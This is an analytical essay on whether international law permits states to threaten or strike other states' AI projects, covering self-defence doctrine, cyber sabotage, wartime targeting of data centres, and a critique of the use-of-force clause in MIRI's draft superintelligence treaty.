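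The largest difference between attacking nuclear programmes and attacking AI projects is the likely retaliation. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation did little to deter attacks on nuclear programmes, but most of the attacks so far hit states without nuclear weapons. Iraq's missile attack on Dimona in 1991 was an exception, and Iraq was already losing a war. No government has bombed a nuclear-armed state's most valued technology in peacetime. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, responded to the 2026 campaign with attacks across the Gulf and a blockade that raised fuel prices around the world. The United States or China could retaliate far more severely, which would probably deter most governments from going beyond deniable sabotage.

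Delay is the only respect in which an attack on AI might achieve more than an attack on a nuclear programme. Critics of the 2025 strikes on Iran treated a delay of a few months as a failure, because Iran had no competitor to overtake it and could simply have reached its goal a little later. In AI, China is only a few months behind the leading American companies, so an attack that held those companies up for six months could wipe out their lead if Chinese developers carried on at full speed. China has the most to gain from a short delay, since Russia could not use the time, but China also has a large AI industry that the United States could attack in return.

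## Whether international law permits such threats and attacks

A peacetime missile strike on another state's AI project would almost certainly be illegal, and so would threatening one. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any other state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Charter's rules on force also bind all states as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

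A state may lawfully use force in another state if that state consents, as when a government invites foreign troops. The UN Security Council may also authorise force to deal with a threat to peace. Otherwise a state has to rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which it may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". Defensive force must be proportionate, and it must be necessary, which means peaceful alternatives have failed or are unavailable. The defender must immediately report its actions to the Security Council.

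### Threats

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court reasoned in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that if a use of force would be illegal, a threat to use it is illegal too. No government told the court otherwise, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence.

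Under this rule, the United States may announce that it will retaliate if another state bombs its data centres, provided that the retaliation would be necessary and proportionate. But a lagging state can't lawfully threaten to bomb them unless training stops, because nobody has attacked it. Since MAIM depends on threats to act first, its supporters can't rely on the usual legal defence of nuclear deterrence. Vagueness might help them somewhat, since the judges said that whether a signalled intention counts as a threat depends on various factors. Lawyers generally take "force" to mean armed force, so the rule would not usually cover a threat to stop exporting chips.

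In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice split seven to seven on whether a state may ever use nuclear weapons. The president's casting vote decided that their use would generally be unlawful, but the court could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. A government that considered superintelligence a threat to its survival might cite this passage. But the judges also held unanimously that a nuclear threat must meet all the requirements of Article 51 of the UN Charter. Those requirements include an armed attack, so fear for survival is not enough.

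### When a state may strike first

Read literally, Article 51 would require a state to wait for its enemy to attack before using force in self-defence. Most lawyers accept a narrow exception dating from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate. Lawyers call this the Caroline standard for anticipatory self-defence, and it covers what earlier sections called a preemptive attack.

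The legal scholar Marko Milanovic describes three positions in an article that Middle East Eye summarised. Some lawyers allow force only after an attack. Others also allow it against an imminent attack, and a few allow it against threats that may arise later, especially existential ones. Milanovic reports that most international lawyers consider preventive force "legally untenable". Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame takes the strictest view, maintaining in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that even preemptive strikes are always illegal without the Security Council's approval.

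Much of the dispute is about what "imminent" means. In Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), Nicholas Tsagourias argues that governments should look beyond how soon an attack will come. He draws on two sets of principles, one published by Chatham House and the other by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. They include these factors:

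- how likely the attack is
- how much harm it would do
- whether the enemy has attacked before
- whether the defender will have another chance to stop it

On this view, a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" even if the attack is some way off. Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted versions of this broader test. Tsagourias argues that a state that must wait for a nuclear strike may have no practical way to defend itself afterwards.

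Terry Gill disagrees in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025). He accepts force against an attack that is clearly coming in the reasonably near future, but thinks dropping the time limit would make self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". Even in cases involving weapons of mass destruction, he would require persuasive evidence that the enemy could soon launch a serious attack and had begun preparing one, and that nothing short of force could prevent it. Only a handful of states have accepted the broader test, so Gill's account of current law is better supported, and Tsagourias's argument works better as a case for changing that law.

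### How states judged the attacks on Iraq and Iran

Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to condemn the attack. In *Resolution 487* (1981), they called it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, told Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of attack, and affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme. They also considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no penalty on Israel.

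The United States voted for the resolution, and its reasoning would also apply to AI. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) notes that American officials found no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack and said that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify defensive force.

Israel justified its attack on Iran in June 2025 on several grounds. In a letter included in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025), Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, described Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as an "existential and imminent threat" and the attack as the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb. He also cited the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in 2024, and called the fighting an "ongoing armed conflict". The United States justified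 its own strikes as collective self-defence of Israel in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (US Mission to the UN, 2025).

The American case therefore depends on the Israeli one, which Galbraith (2025) considers tenuous in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. In early 2025, US intelligence concluded that Iran had not decided to build a bomb and was at least a year from being able to put a nuclear warhead on a ballistic missile. Months had passed since Iran's last direct strikes on Israel, so Israel's attack was hard to present as a necessary response to them.

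At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or rejected the legality of the US strikes, and only Israel clearly supported them. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution condemning the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, but RTÉ (2025) reported that the United States, which has a veto, was likely to oppose it. Unlike in 1981, the Council adopted no condemnation.

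After the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, Ambassador Michael Waltz relied even more on the past to justify it. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), he described the attack as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and argued that any judgement of imminence must account for decades of Iranian conduct. But the US defence secretary had announced in June 2025 that the war was over, as Just Security points out, and old attacks don't create a permanent right to use force. More than 100 international law experts called the start of the new war "a clear violation" of the Charter, according to The Jerusalem Post.

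America's allies were more cautious. Canada and Australia supported the United States, while Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). However, Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

These mild reactions have not created a right to bomb dangerous programmes. Gill explains that silence or sympathy doesn't make new law, and that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside. Nearly all states would have to accept a new exception before it became law. But the reactions suggest that a powerful state can break the rule and face only modest diplomatic consequences. A lagging state that attacked American data centres could not expect the same leniency from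 America's allies.

### Whether training an AI system can justify self-defence

Training an AI system is not an armed attack, because the developer is running calculations on its own computers. Even building weapons is generally lawful. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless that state has accepted the limit.

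In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development. They conclude that China's work is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack, which rules out a response in self-defence. By the same reasoning, China or Russia could not claim self-defence if they attacked American AI projects.

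A state's case for striking first would be strongest if its rival had shown hostile intent. Suppose a government has said it will use superintelligence to disarm other nuclear powers. Suppose also that reliable intelligence shows the system will be ready within weeks and could disable a rival's missiles before anyone could respond, and that negotiations have failed. Under the broader test, the rival could argue that an attack is likely, that it would do enormous harm, and that there will be no later chance to prevent it. Tsagourias's argument about nuclear weapons would then apply about as strongly to AI.

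Without the hostile plan, however, the rival can point only to what American officials in 1981 called military capacity. Iran had fired missiles at Israel and its leaders had called for Israel's destruction, yet many lawyers still denied that another attack was imminent. A foreign government would have far less evidence of an imminent attack when a company is training a commercial model. Even a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and dominant might not be planning to attack anyone, and a state can't claim self-defence because it is losing influence.

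The "last window" argument is also weaker if the window closes early. A government that fears a nuclear bomb can look for enriched uranium and missiles before it acts. With AI, the last chance to strike might come before the system exists and before its owner has decided how to use it, when evidence of a planned attack would be weakest. The Chatham House principles list the risk of misjudging the danger as a factor to weigh, and Debs and Monteiro showed how easily a government acting without firm evidence could attack an innocent state.

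The existing evidence strongly favours the view that international law does not permit such threats or attacks. A threat could even strengthen the target's legal position. If a state lagging in AI declared that it would bomb a rival's data centre next month and moved its missiles into place, the rival would have a much better claim that it faced an imminent armed attack.

### Fear of an accident

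A state might instead fear that a foreign developer will lose control of its system. Self-defence is a weak justification for force in this case, because neither the developer nor its government intends to attack anyone. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. If so, a government that let a company run a reckless experiment would be violating that obligation, and the states it endangered could respond with countermeasures, which can include suspending a trade agreement but not the use of force.

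International law also recognises a plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker stranded outside British waters, to burn off oil that threatened the coast, and no state protested. A runaway AI system would also be a danger that nobody intended, but bombing a data centre would mean attacking another state's territory and probably people inside the building, whereas the tanker was an empty wreck at sea. Necessity also can't excuse breaching a peremptory norm, and lawyers widely agree that the ban on aggression is one.

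Other governments might tolerate the strike anyway. Gill lists some possible examples of unlawful but excusable force, including the US naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. In these cases a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the force was limited to the emergency. A small strike on a system that its owner refused to shut down might also be excused if other states shared the attacker's fear, but the attacker could not count on this.

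### When a cyber operation amounts to force

Lawyers usually judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations, including corrupting a rival's training data, would probably not count. Many lawyers argue that the Stuxnet worm did, though no state has officially taken that position.

An operation that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters the other is free to decide. Corn and Jensen believe carefully designed sabotage might comply with this rule too. They consider the saboteur's intent, so in their view an operation meant to dictate another state's choices is more likely to be unlawful.

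A government that secretly slows a rival's project may have a better legal defence than one that warns it will keep sabotaging the project until the work stops, because such a warning is openly coercive. Lindsay and Gartzke point out that secret methods make poor threats, and the law may give governments another reason to keep sabotage secret rather than threaten it.

| Peacetime measure against an AI project | Likely legal position |
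|---|---|
| Embargo on chips | Not force, but may break a trade agreement |
| Spying, including theft of a model | No general international ban, though it breaks the target's own laws |
| Corrupting data or slowing a training run | Usually not force, but may be unlawful intervention |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment or kills people | Probably force |
| Missile strike on a data centre | Force, and illegal unless an exception applies |

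### Data centres as targets in wartime

Once war has begun, the law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI can meet both conditions, but one that only trained a military model in the past does not.

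The attacker has to establish this beforehand and treat the building as civilian if there is real doubt. Iranian state television claimed that Iran struck Amazon's data centres to identify their role in supporting enemy forces, but identifying a site's role does not justify attacking it. There is no public evidence that any army was using those sites, so a final legal judgement isn't possible.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would also count damage to its civilian servers as civilian harm. On either view, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Death or injury caused by a hospital losing its computer systems would count if the attacker could foresee it, but the inconvenience of a failed banking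 app would not. The military gain is smaller if the enemy has copies of its data elsewhere.

These rules make it easier to justify attacking AI that an army already uses than AI that might become dangerous. A state at war could lawfully bomb a data centre used to choose targets for enemy missiles. If it bombed a data centre because a company was training a model there that might one day be decisive, it would be relying on the sort of speculative military advantage that the law excludes.

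### What an AI treaty can authorise

A treaty limiting AI could include a right to use force, but it could not give its members a right to bomb states that had not joined it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A state that stayed out would therefore remain free to train systems that the members had banned.

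Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Article 44 doesn't allow states to save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. A clause plainly authorising aggression against states outside the treaty could therefore make its limits on AI void too. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations also override any conflicting obligations in other treaties. These rules would limit how states could use a clause such as the one on "Protective Actions" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

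Members have more freedom to threaten or use force against each other, since a state can consent to force on its own territory. It is less clear whether a state can give that consent irrevocably, years in advance. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, but Cyprus has always denied that the treaty permitted force.

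A treaty is void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to an agreement on AI, but a government that signed because a rival had threatened to bomb its data centres could later argue that the agreement never bound it. The threat would then have worsened the commitment problem by giving that government a legal way out. Economic pressure doesn't have this effect, because the states that negotiated the convention left it out of Article 52.

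Unlike an AI treaty, the Security Council can authorise force against any state once it finds a threat to peace, even if nobody has attacked, so it could act on the risk of an accident. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It can also impose duties on states that never joined a treaty, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan thought that a government with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Council, according to iranians.global.

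But the Council needs nine votes and no veto from its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). A permanent member has to abstain from some votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but not from votes on authorising force, so the United States and China could each block action against their own AI projects. A regional alliance can't get around the veto, because Article 53 of the Charter requires the Council's approval for regional enforcement too. The Council could realistically authorise force only against a country without a veto, and only if none of the five used its veto to protect that country.

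## Draft treaties that provide for the use of force

In 1946 the United States proposed that states caught building atomic bombs should face punishment that no government could block. This was the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control, and it failed partly because of the veto that protects the five permanent members of the Security Council. Some draft treaties on AI now contain similar threats, and they raise the same problem of how to punish a state strong enough to retaliate.

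### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman to represent the United States, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the activities that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect less dangerous work. Once this system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

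Most of these ideas came from a report that two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, oversaw that spring. Their report relied on early warning. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so a state that wanted bombs would have to seize plants openly and then probably work for a year or more to build any, giving the others time to respond. Baruch thought this was too weak. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. Acheson thought this demand was useless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. He also thought it would give Moscow a reason to refuse.

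Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out inspections afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and by 1948 the talks had collapsed.

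The veto was only part of the reason the Baruch Plan failed. The plan would have let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, a closed country, and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Countries friendly to the United States would have held a majority in any vote on punishment. Stalin was already racing to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan that stopped him. Each government wanted the other to disarm or open up to inspection first, because neither trusted the other to keep its word later.

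### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in *TIME* that this was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the halt and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large training runs.

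Some readers took this as a call for violence against AI companies. Yudkowsky answered that he meant force used by governments, under a treaty whose terms everyone knew beforehand. His proposal still went further than Baruch's in one respect, because it allowed for an airstrike on a country that had never signed the treaty, while Baruch wanted to punish states that broke an agreement they had made.

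### What Article XII allows

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit they are not well versed in international law. MIRI's technical governance team published a longer version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and has since revised it.

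Both versions ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This is a low limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that about 30 models had used more than ten times as many by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Both also require members to place under international monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000.

Article XII of the book's draft treaty covers "Protective Actions" against forbidden AI development. It opens by claiming that states may need to act before an attack because superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and it cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Most international lawyers would reject that reading of the Charter.

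**Trigger.** A member may act against any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, that is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to try. The accuser doesn't have to prove that the target wants superintelligence, because the book's definitions count unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build it. A company training an ordinary chatbot above those limits in a country outside the treaty could therefore expose that country to attack.

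**Evidence.** The member needs "credible evidence". The article doesn't define this or require anyone else to examine the evidence before the member acts.

Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception is wide because AI research moves fast and the article itself cites the speed of the threat as a reason to act early.

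**Permitted actions.** Members may sabotage AI development by hacking, seize chips, destroy AI hardware by military means, and disable facilities that directly enable AI development. The list gives examples and doesn't rule out any kind of weapon. Attackers must keep harm to civilians and essential services low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter because it forbids excessive harm to civilians even if the mission requires it.

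A member may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military goals. It also may not permanently occupy the target's land, but the article doesn't mention temporary occupation.

**Public statement.** The attacker has to explain publicly why it is acting, which activities and assets it is targeting, and what would make it stop, and it has to commit to stopping if that happens. It should do this when the action begins "or as soon as security permits".

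**Termination.** The attack has to end once the treaty's officials certify that the forbidden work has stopped, the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The first two conditions depend on access to the site. After the 2025 strikes, Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed facilities for more than a year. If a target under the treaty did the same, only the attacker could declare that the threat had passed.

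Members agree not to regard a "measured" Protective Action as provocation or aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This applies even to a member that other members have bombed, although that member could argue that the attack wasn't measured.

The treaty's executive council later decides whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If not, it can order more monitoring of the attacker's AI work, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. The first two penalties are better suited to a state that broke the AI limits than to one that attacked the wrong target.

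Under the book's draft, a member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. It remains open to Protective Actions after it leaves. States that never join are equally open to them but haven't promised not to retaliate, which gives a nuclear-armed state a reason to stay out. The draft offsets this with benefits for members, such as access to supervised chips.

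### How the draft changed

The wording of Article XII has hardly changed since the book version, but the institutions around it have:

| | Book version (September 2025) | MIRI's report (November 2025, as revised) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 seats, five of them for the Security Council's permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority vote | By unanimous consensus |
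| Who certifies that the threat is over | A new international agency | The coalition of members |
| What happens after a review | The council reports to a conference of all members | No such report |
| How the draft expresses most duties | "Parties shall not regard..." | "Parties do not regard..." |

The change of wording in the last row may matter in a dispute, because treaties usually mark a binding duty with "shall". The change to the council matters more. The book version resembles Baruch's plan, since the great powers sit on the council but a majority can outvote any of them. The report's version gives the United States and China each a veto, which makes it easier to imagine either signing.

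A drawback of the veto is that the United States or China could use it to block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Russia did much the same in February 2022, when it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The veto also can't stop an attack, because a member needs no vote to take a Protective Action.

The main text of *An International Agreement* is more cautious about force than the draft treaty in its appendix. The main text describes diplomacy and sanctions, then mentions "other means at their disposal" for disrupting AI development, while the treaty includes military strikes. When the paper appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026, its abstract mentioned chip tracking and limits on research but not military action.

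### Why the drafters wrote the threat down

Many arms control treaties leave the threat of force against violators unstated. MIRI considered doing the same in its report, but chose to be explicit because it regards deterrence as central to the agreement and thinks it works better when everyone knows what will happen. Stating the threat also let MIRI attach limits to it, such as the public statement and the ban on taking territory.

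The argument about limits is the stronger of the two. A state that expects to attack forbidden projects anyway can do less harm if it has already agreed to rules. MIRI likewise presents the whole agreement as a way to avoid war. Governments that come to understand the danger may attack one another's projects, so the draft offers them inspections, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to withdraw.

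The argument about clarity is weaker, because a clear threat deters only if others believe it. A small country with a few clusters may well believe a member's threat, but a written clause would do little to convince a nuclear power that anyone would bomb it. The clause could also reduce support for the treaty in countries whose voters or courts object to authorising war in advance.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the same team, suggests that the clause is more than a deterrent. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany. Such alliances aim to defeat a threat rather than deter it. The essay predicts that some powerful actors will be so attracted by the prospect of winning the race that nothing would deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.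 If that is right, members should expect to use Article XII at some point.

An important weakness in the comparison with wartime alliances is that Germany had already invaded several countries when the alliance against it formed, so its members didn't have to agree on whether the threat was real. The essay concedes that the danger from AI is less clear and isn't external in the same way, but predicts that it will become clearer with time.

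The drafters cite several precedents for Article XII, including UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm, the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The bombing of Iraq is a poor example of enforcement. The United States and Britain bombed the country for four days because it was obstructing weapons inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the bombing began, and Iraq didn't let inspectors back in for almost four years. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time of these actions.

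### Two drafts that would work differently

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same limit of 10^24 operations but doesn't authorise force. Each member would stop forbidden work within its own borders, test emergency plans for halting a training run, and report suspicions of dangerous AI development to the Security Council. Members would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an agency to enforce the treaty.

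This draft gives no member a pretext for bombing anyone. But it provides no penalty for a state that keeps training AI models, and the United States or China could veto action in the Security Council. A government that was sure superintelligence would kill everyone might attack anyway, without having accepted any of Article XII's restrictions.

Miotti later co-wrote *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which concluded that middle powers can't reliably deter a race between superpowers. In December 2025 the same group published *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposed a way for middle powers to deter one together, through an agreement that could start without either superpower. The agreement would push the superpowers to accept inspections and limits on AI training, such as those in MIRI's draft.

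The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By rough current figures, the European Union and India together would meet both thresholds. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would easily meet the economic threshold but have only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large countries to join. Many such countries have less to lose from a dispute over AI trade, but also less money to withstand one. Waiting for the thresholds also means that early members would not have to confront a superpower while they are few.

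Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, all members would raise the penalties together:

1. tighter export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, members would treat the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Most lawyers would reject this claim too.

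Acting together has two advantages over Article XII. The superpower would know the consequences of each step in advance, and it couldn't easily single out one member for retaliation. But it could still offer one member a trade deal or threaten to withdraw its troops from another. Members could punish those that gave in, though this would mean fighting a trade war with their own allies as well.

Timing is a more serious problem. The drafters accept that a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may put up with enormous economic losses to get it first. Sanctions would then fail when they mattered most, and members would be left with the threat of force against the United States or China. Few could carry out that threat. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but each would be risking its own destruction to stop a project it might be wrong about.

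### Whether a treaty would need force

Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a trust dilemma, think that enforcement would rarely require force. Once leaders understood how dangerous racing was, the prospect of war might be sufficient enforcement.

They give an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

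The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value is *T* instead of 2, a state holds back only when *p* is above 1/(11 − *T*):

| Value of racing alone (*T*) | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

Penalties matter most in the last row. Suppose a government values racing alone at 12 because it expects to control superintelligence and dominate its rival. It will race whatever it believes about that rival. If sanctions or sabotage would lower the value to 7, it will hold back when it is at least 25% confident that its rival will too.

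This is the main disagreement with MIRI. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders understand that winning would be dangerous, so a treaty mostly needs to reassure them. MIRI's drafters worry about leaders who don't believe it. Each view may be right about some governments, but a treaty meant to cover the whole world has to deal with the most reckless ones. Deterring them need not involve airstrikes, since in this example a loss of trade worth 5 would work just as well.

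### A suspected cluster in a nuclear-armed state

A hypothetical case illustrates the risks of Article XII. Suppose MIRI's agreement is in force and the United States, China and most other states have joined, but a nuclear-armed state, N, never did. Satellites detect a new building in N that draws about 15 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. An engineer who has fled N tells a member's intelligence service that the chips are training a general-purpose model.

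The drafters hope to prevent such a case. MIRI expects members to control nearly all production of advanced chips and to deny them to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. But N might have bought thousands of chips before the treaty began, or smuggled them in since.

#### Weak evidence

If N were a member, it would have to acknowledge an inquiry within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In the book version, it would also have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council called for an inspection. Because N is not a member, it can ignore all requests.

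N may also have an innocent reason to keep inspectors out. Nuclear powers use supercomputers to simulate their warheads, and the book's draft counts every supercomputer as a cluster that needs monitoring. If the building housed a supercomputer used for these simulations, a strike on it would look to N like an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

The proposed remedy is to collect more evidence by pooling members' intelligence, protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. This would help, although even on-site inspectors can raise false alarms. But a member would not have to show the others its evidence before acting, so it could act on a single defector's story.

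#### How much time the members have

Members are supposed to try sanctions first and appeal to the Security Council. MIRI describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware, and cites Iran and North Korea as examples of how the world treats states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is the closer match for N. It built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and no state has bombed its nuclear sites since.

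Sanctions take months to work, whereas 10,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in just over two days. Any member that wanted to skip the milder steps could therefore argue that the situation was time-sensitive. But N would need more than three weeks to reach 10^25 operations with those chips, and companies passed that level in 2023 without building a superintelligence.

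The members may have more time than the legal limit suggests, but not necessarily much more. According to MIRI's report, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, N could get the results of a 10^25 run with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, which would take two and a half days. The drafters set a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so crossing it is a sensible reason to ask questions but a poor reason to start bombing.

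#### Whether the danger justifies a strike

Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a third of humanity. The expected death toll is about 1.7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the strike is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1.7 percentage points.

Even for a leader who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, whether a strike passes this test depends on how likely this one cluster is to produce superintelligence. If the chance is 1%, destroying the cluster lowers the risk of extinction by at most one percentage point, and the strike fails. If the chance is 10%, the strike passes easily, provided that it works and N can't carry on elsewhere. Someone who also counts future generations would consider a strike justified at a lower chance. Members could therefore disagree about attacking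 N even if they agreed completely about the danger of superintelligence.

#### One member acting alone

Article XII allows each member to act on its own judgement, so N's most frightened neighbour might attack while the others were still discussing sanctions. N wouldn't know whether the whole coalition was behind the attack, and might retaliate against several members at once. The attacker couldn't count on help, because the book's draft doesn't oblige members to defend one another.

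The drafters set deadlines of hours and days for settling disputes, hoping that members would wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They could still have required a council vote before an attack, just as the middle-power agreement makes its penalties depend on shared red lines. A vote would take time and might be blocked, but in a case like N's, delay could be more useful than a quick response.

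#### A target that never promised to hold back

The treaty's ban on retaliation doesn't bind N. N's leaders may also fear that the missiles flying towards the data centre are the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, and may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The public statement is meant to reassure them by naming the target and the conditions under which the attack would stop. But the attacker may delay the statement until after the strike for security reasons, and N would have little reason to trust it.

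A warning would make the attacker's intentions clearer, but N could use the time to move its chips or prepare its defences. The drafters' only answer is to persuade N to join and to make the threat clear enough that it never has to be carried out. If N retaliated, the other members would struggle to present themselves as neutral mediators, because they would already have promised not to treat the original strike as aggression.

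#### A pretext for other aims

N's enemies might use the cluster as an excuse to weaken N. The drafters forbid this and require the attacker to name its targets publicly, so that others can compare them with what it hits. This would be useful against an obvious land grab, but less so in ambiguous cases. For example, aircraft might have to destroy N's radars and air defences to reach the data centre safely. The attacker could say the mission required this, but N would see a campaign against its armed forces, much as the adversary did in Manzo's satellite example.

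Attackers can also expand their aims once the fighting has begun. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 went far beyond nuclear sites. The council could condemn an attack that went too far, but only afterwards, and N would have to decide how to respond long before then.

#### An accused state on the council

N has no seat on the council in MIRI's report. The book version reserves seats for all five permanent members of the Security Council but does not explain what happens if one of them never joins. If N were Russia, it might claim a seat on the body that was judging it.

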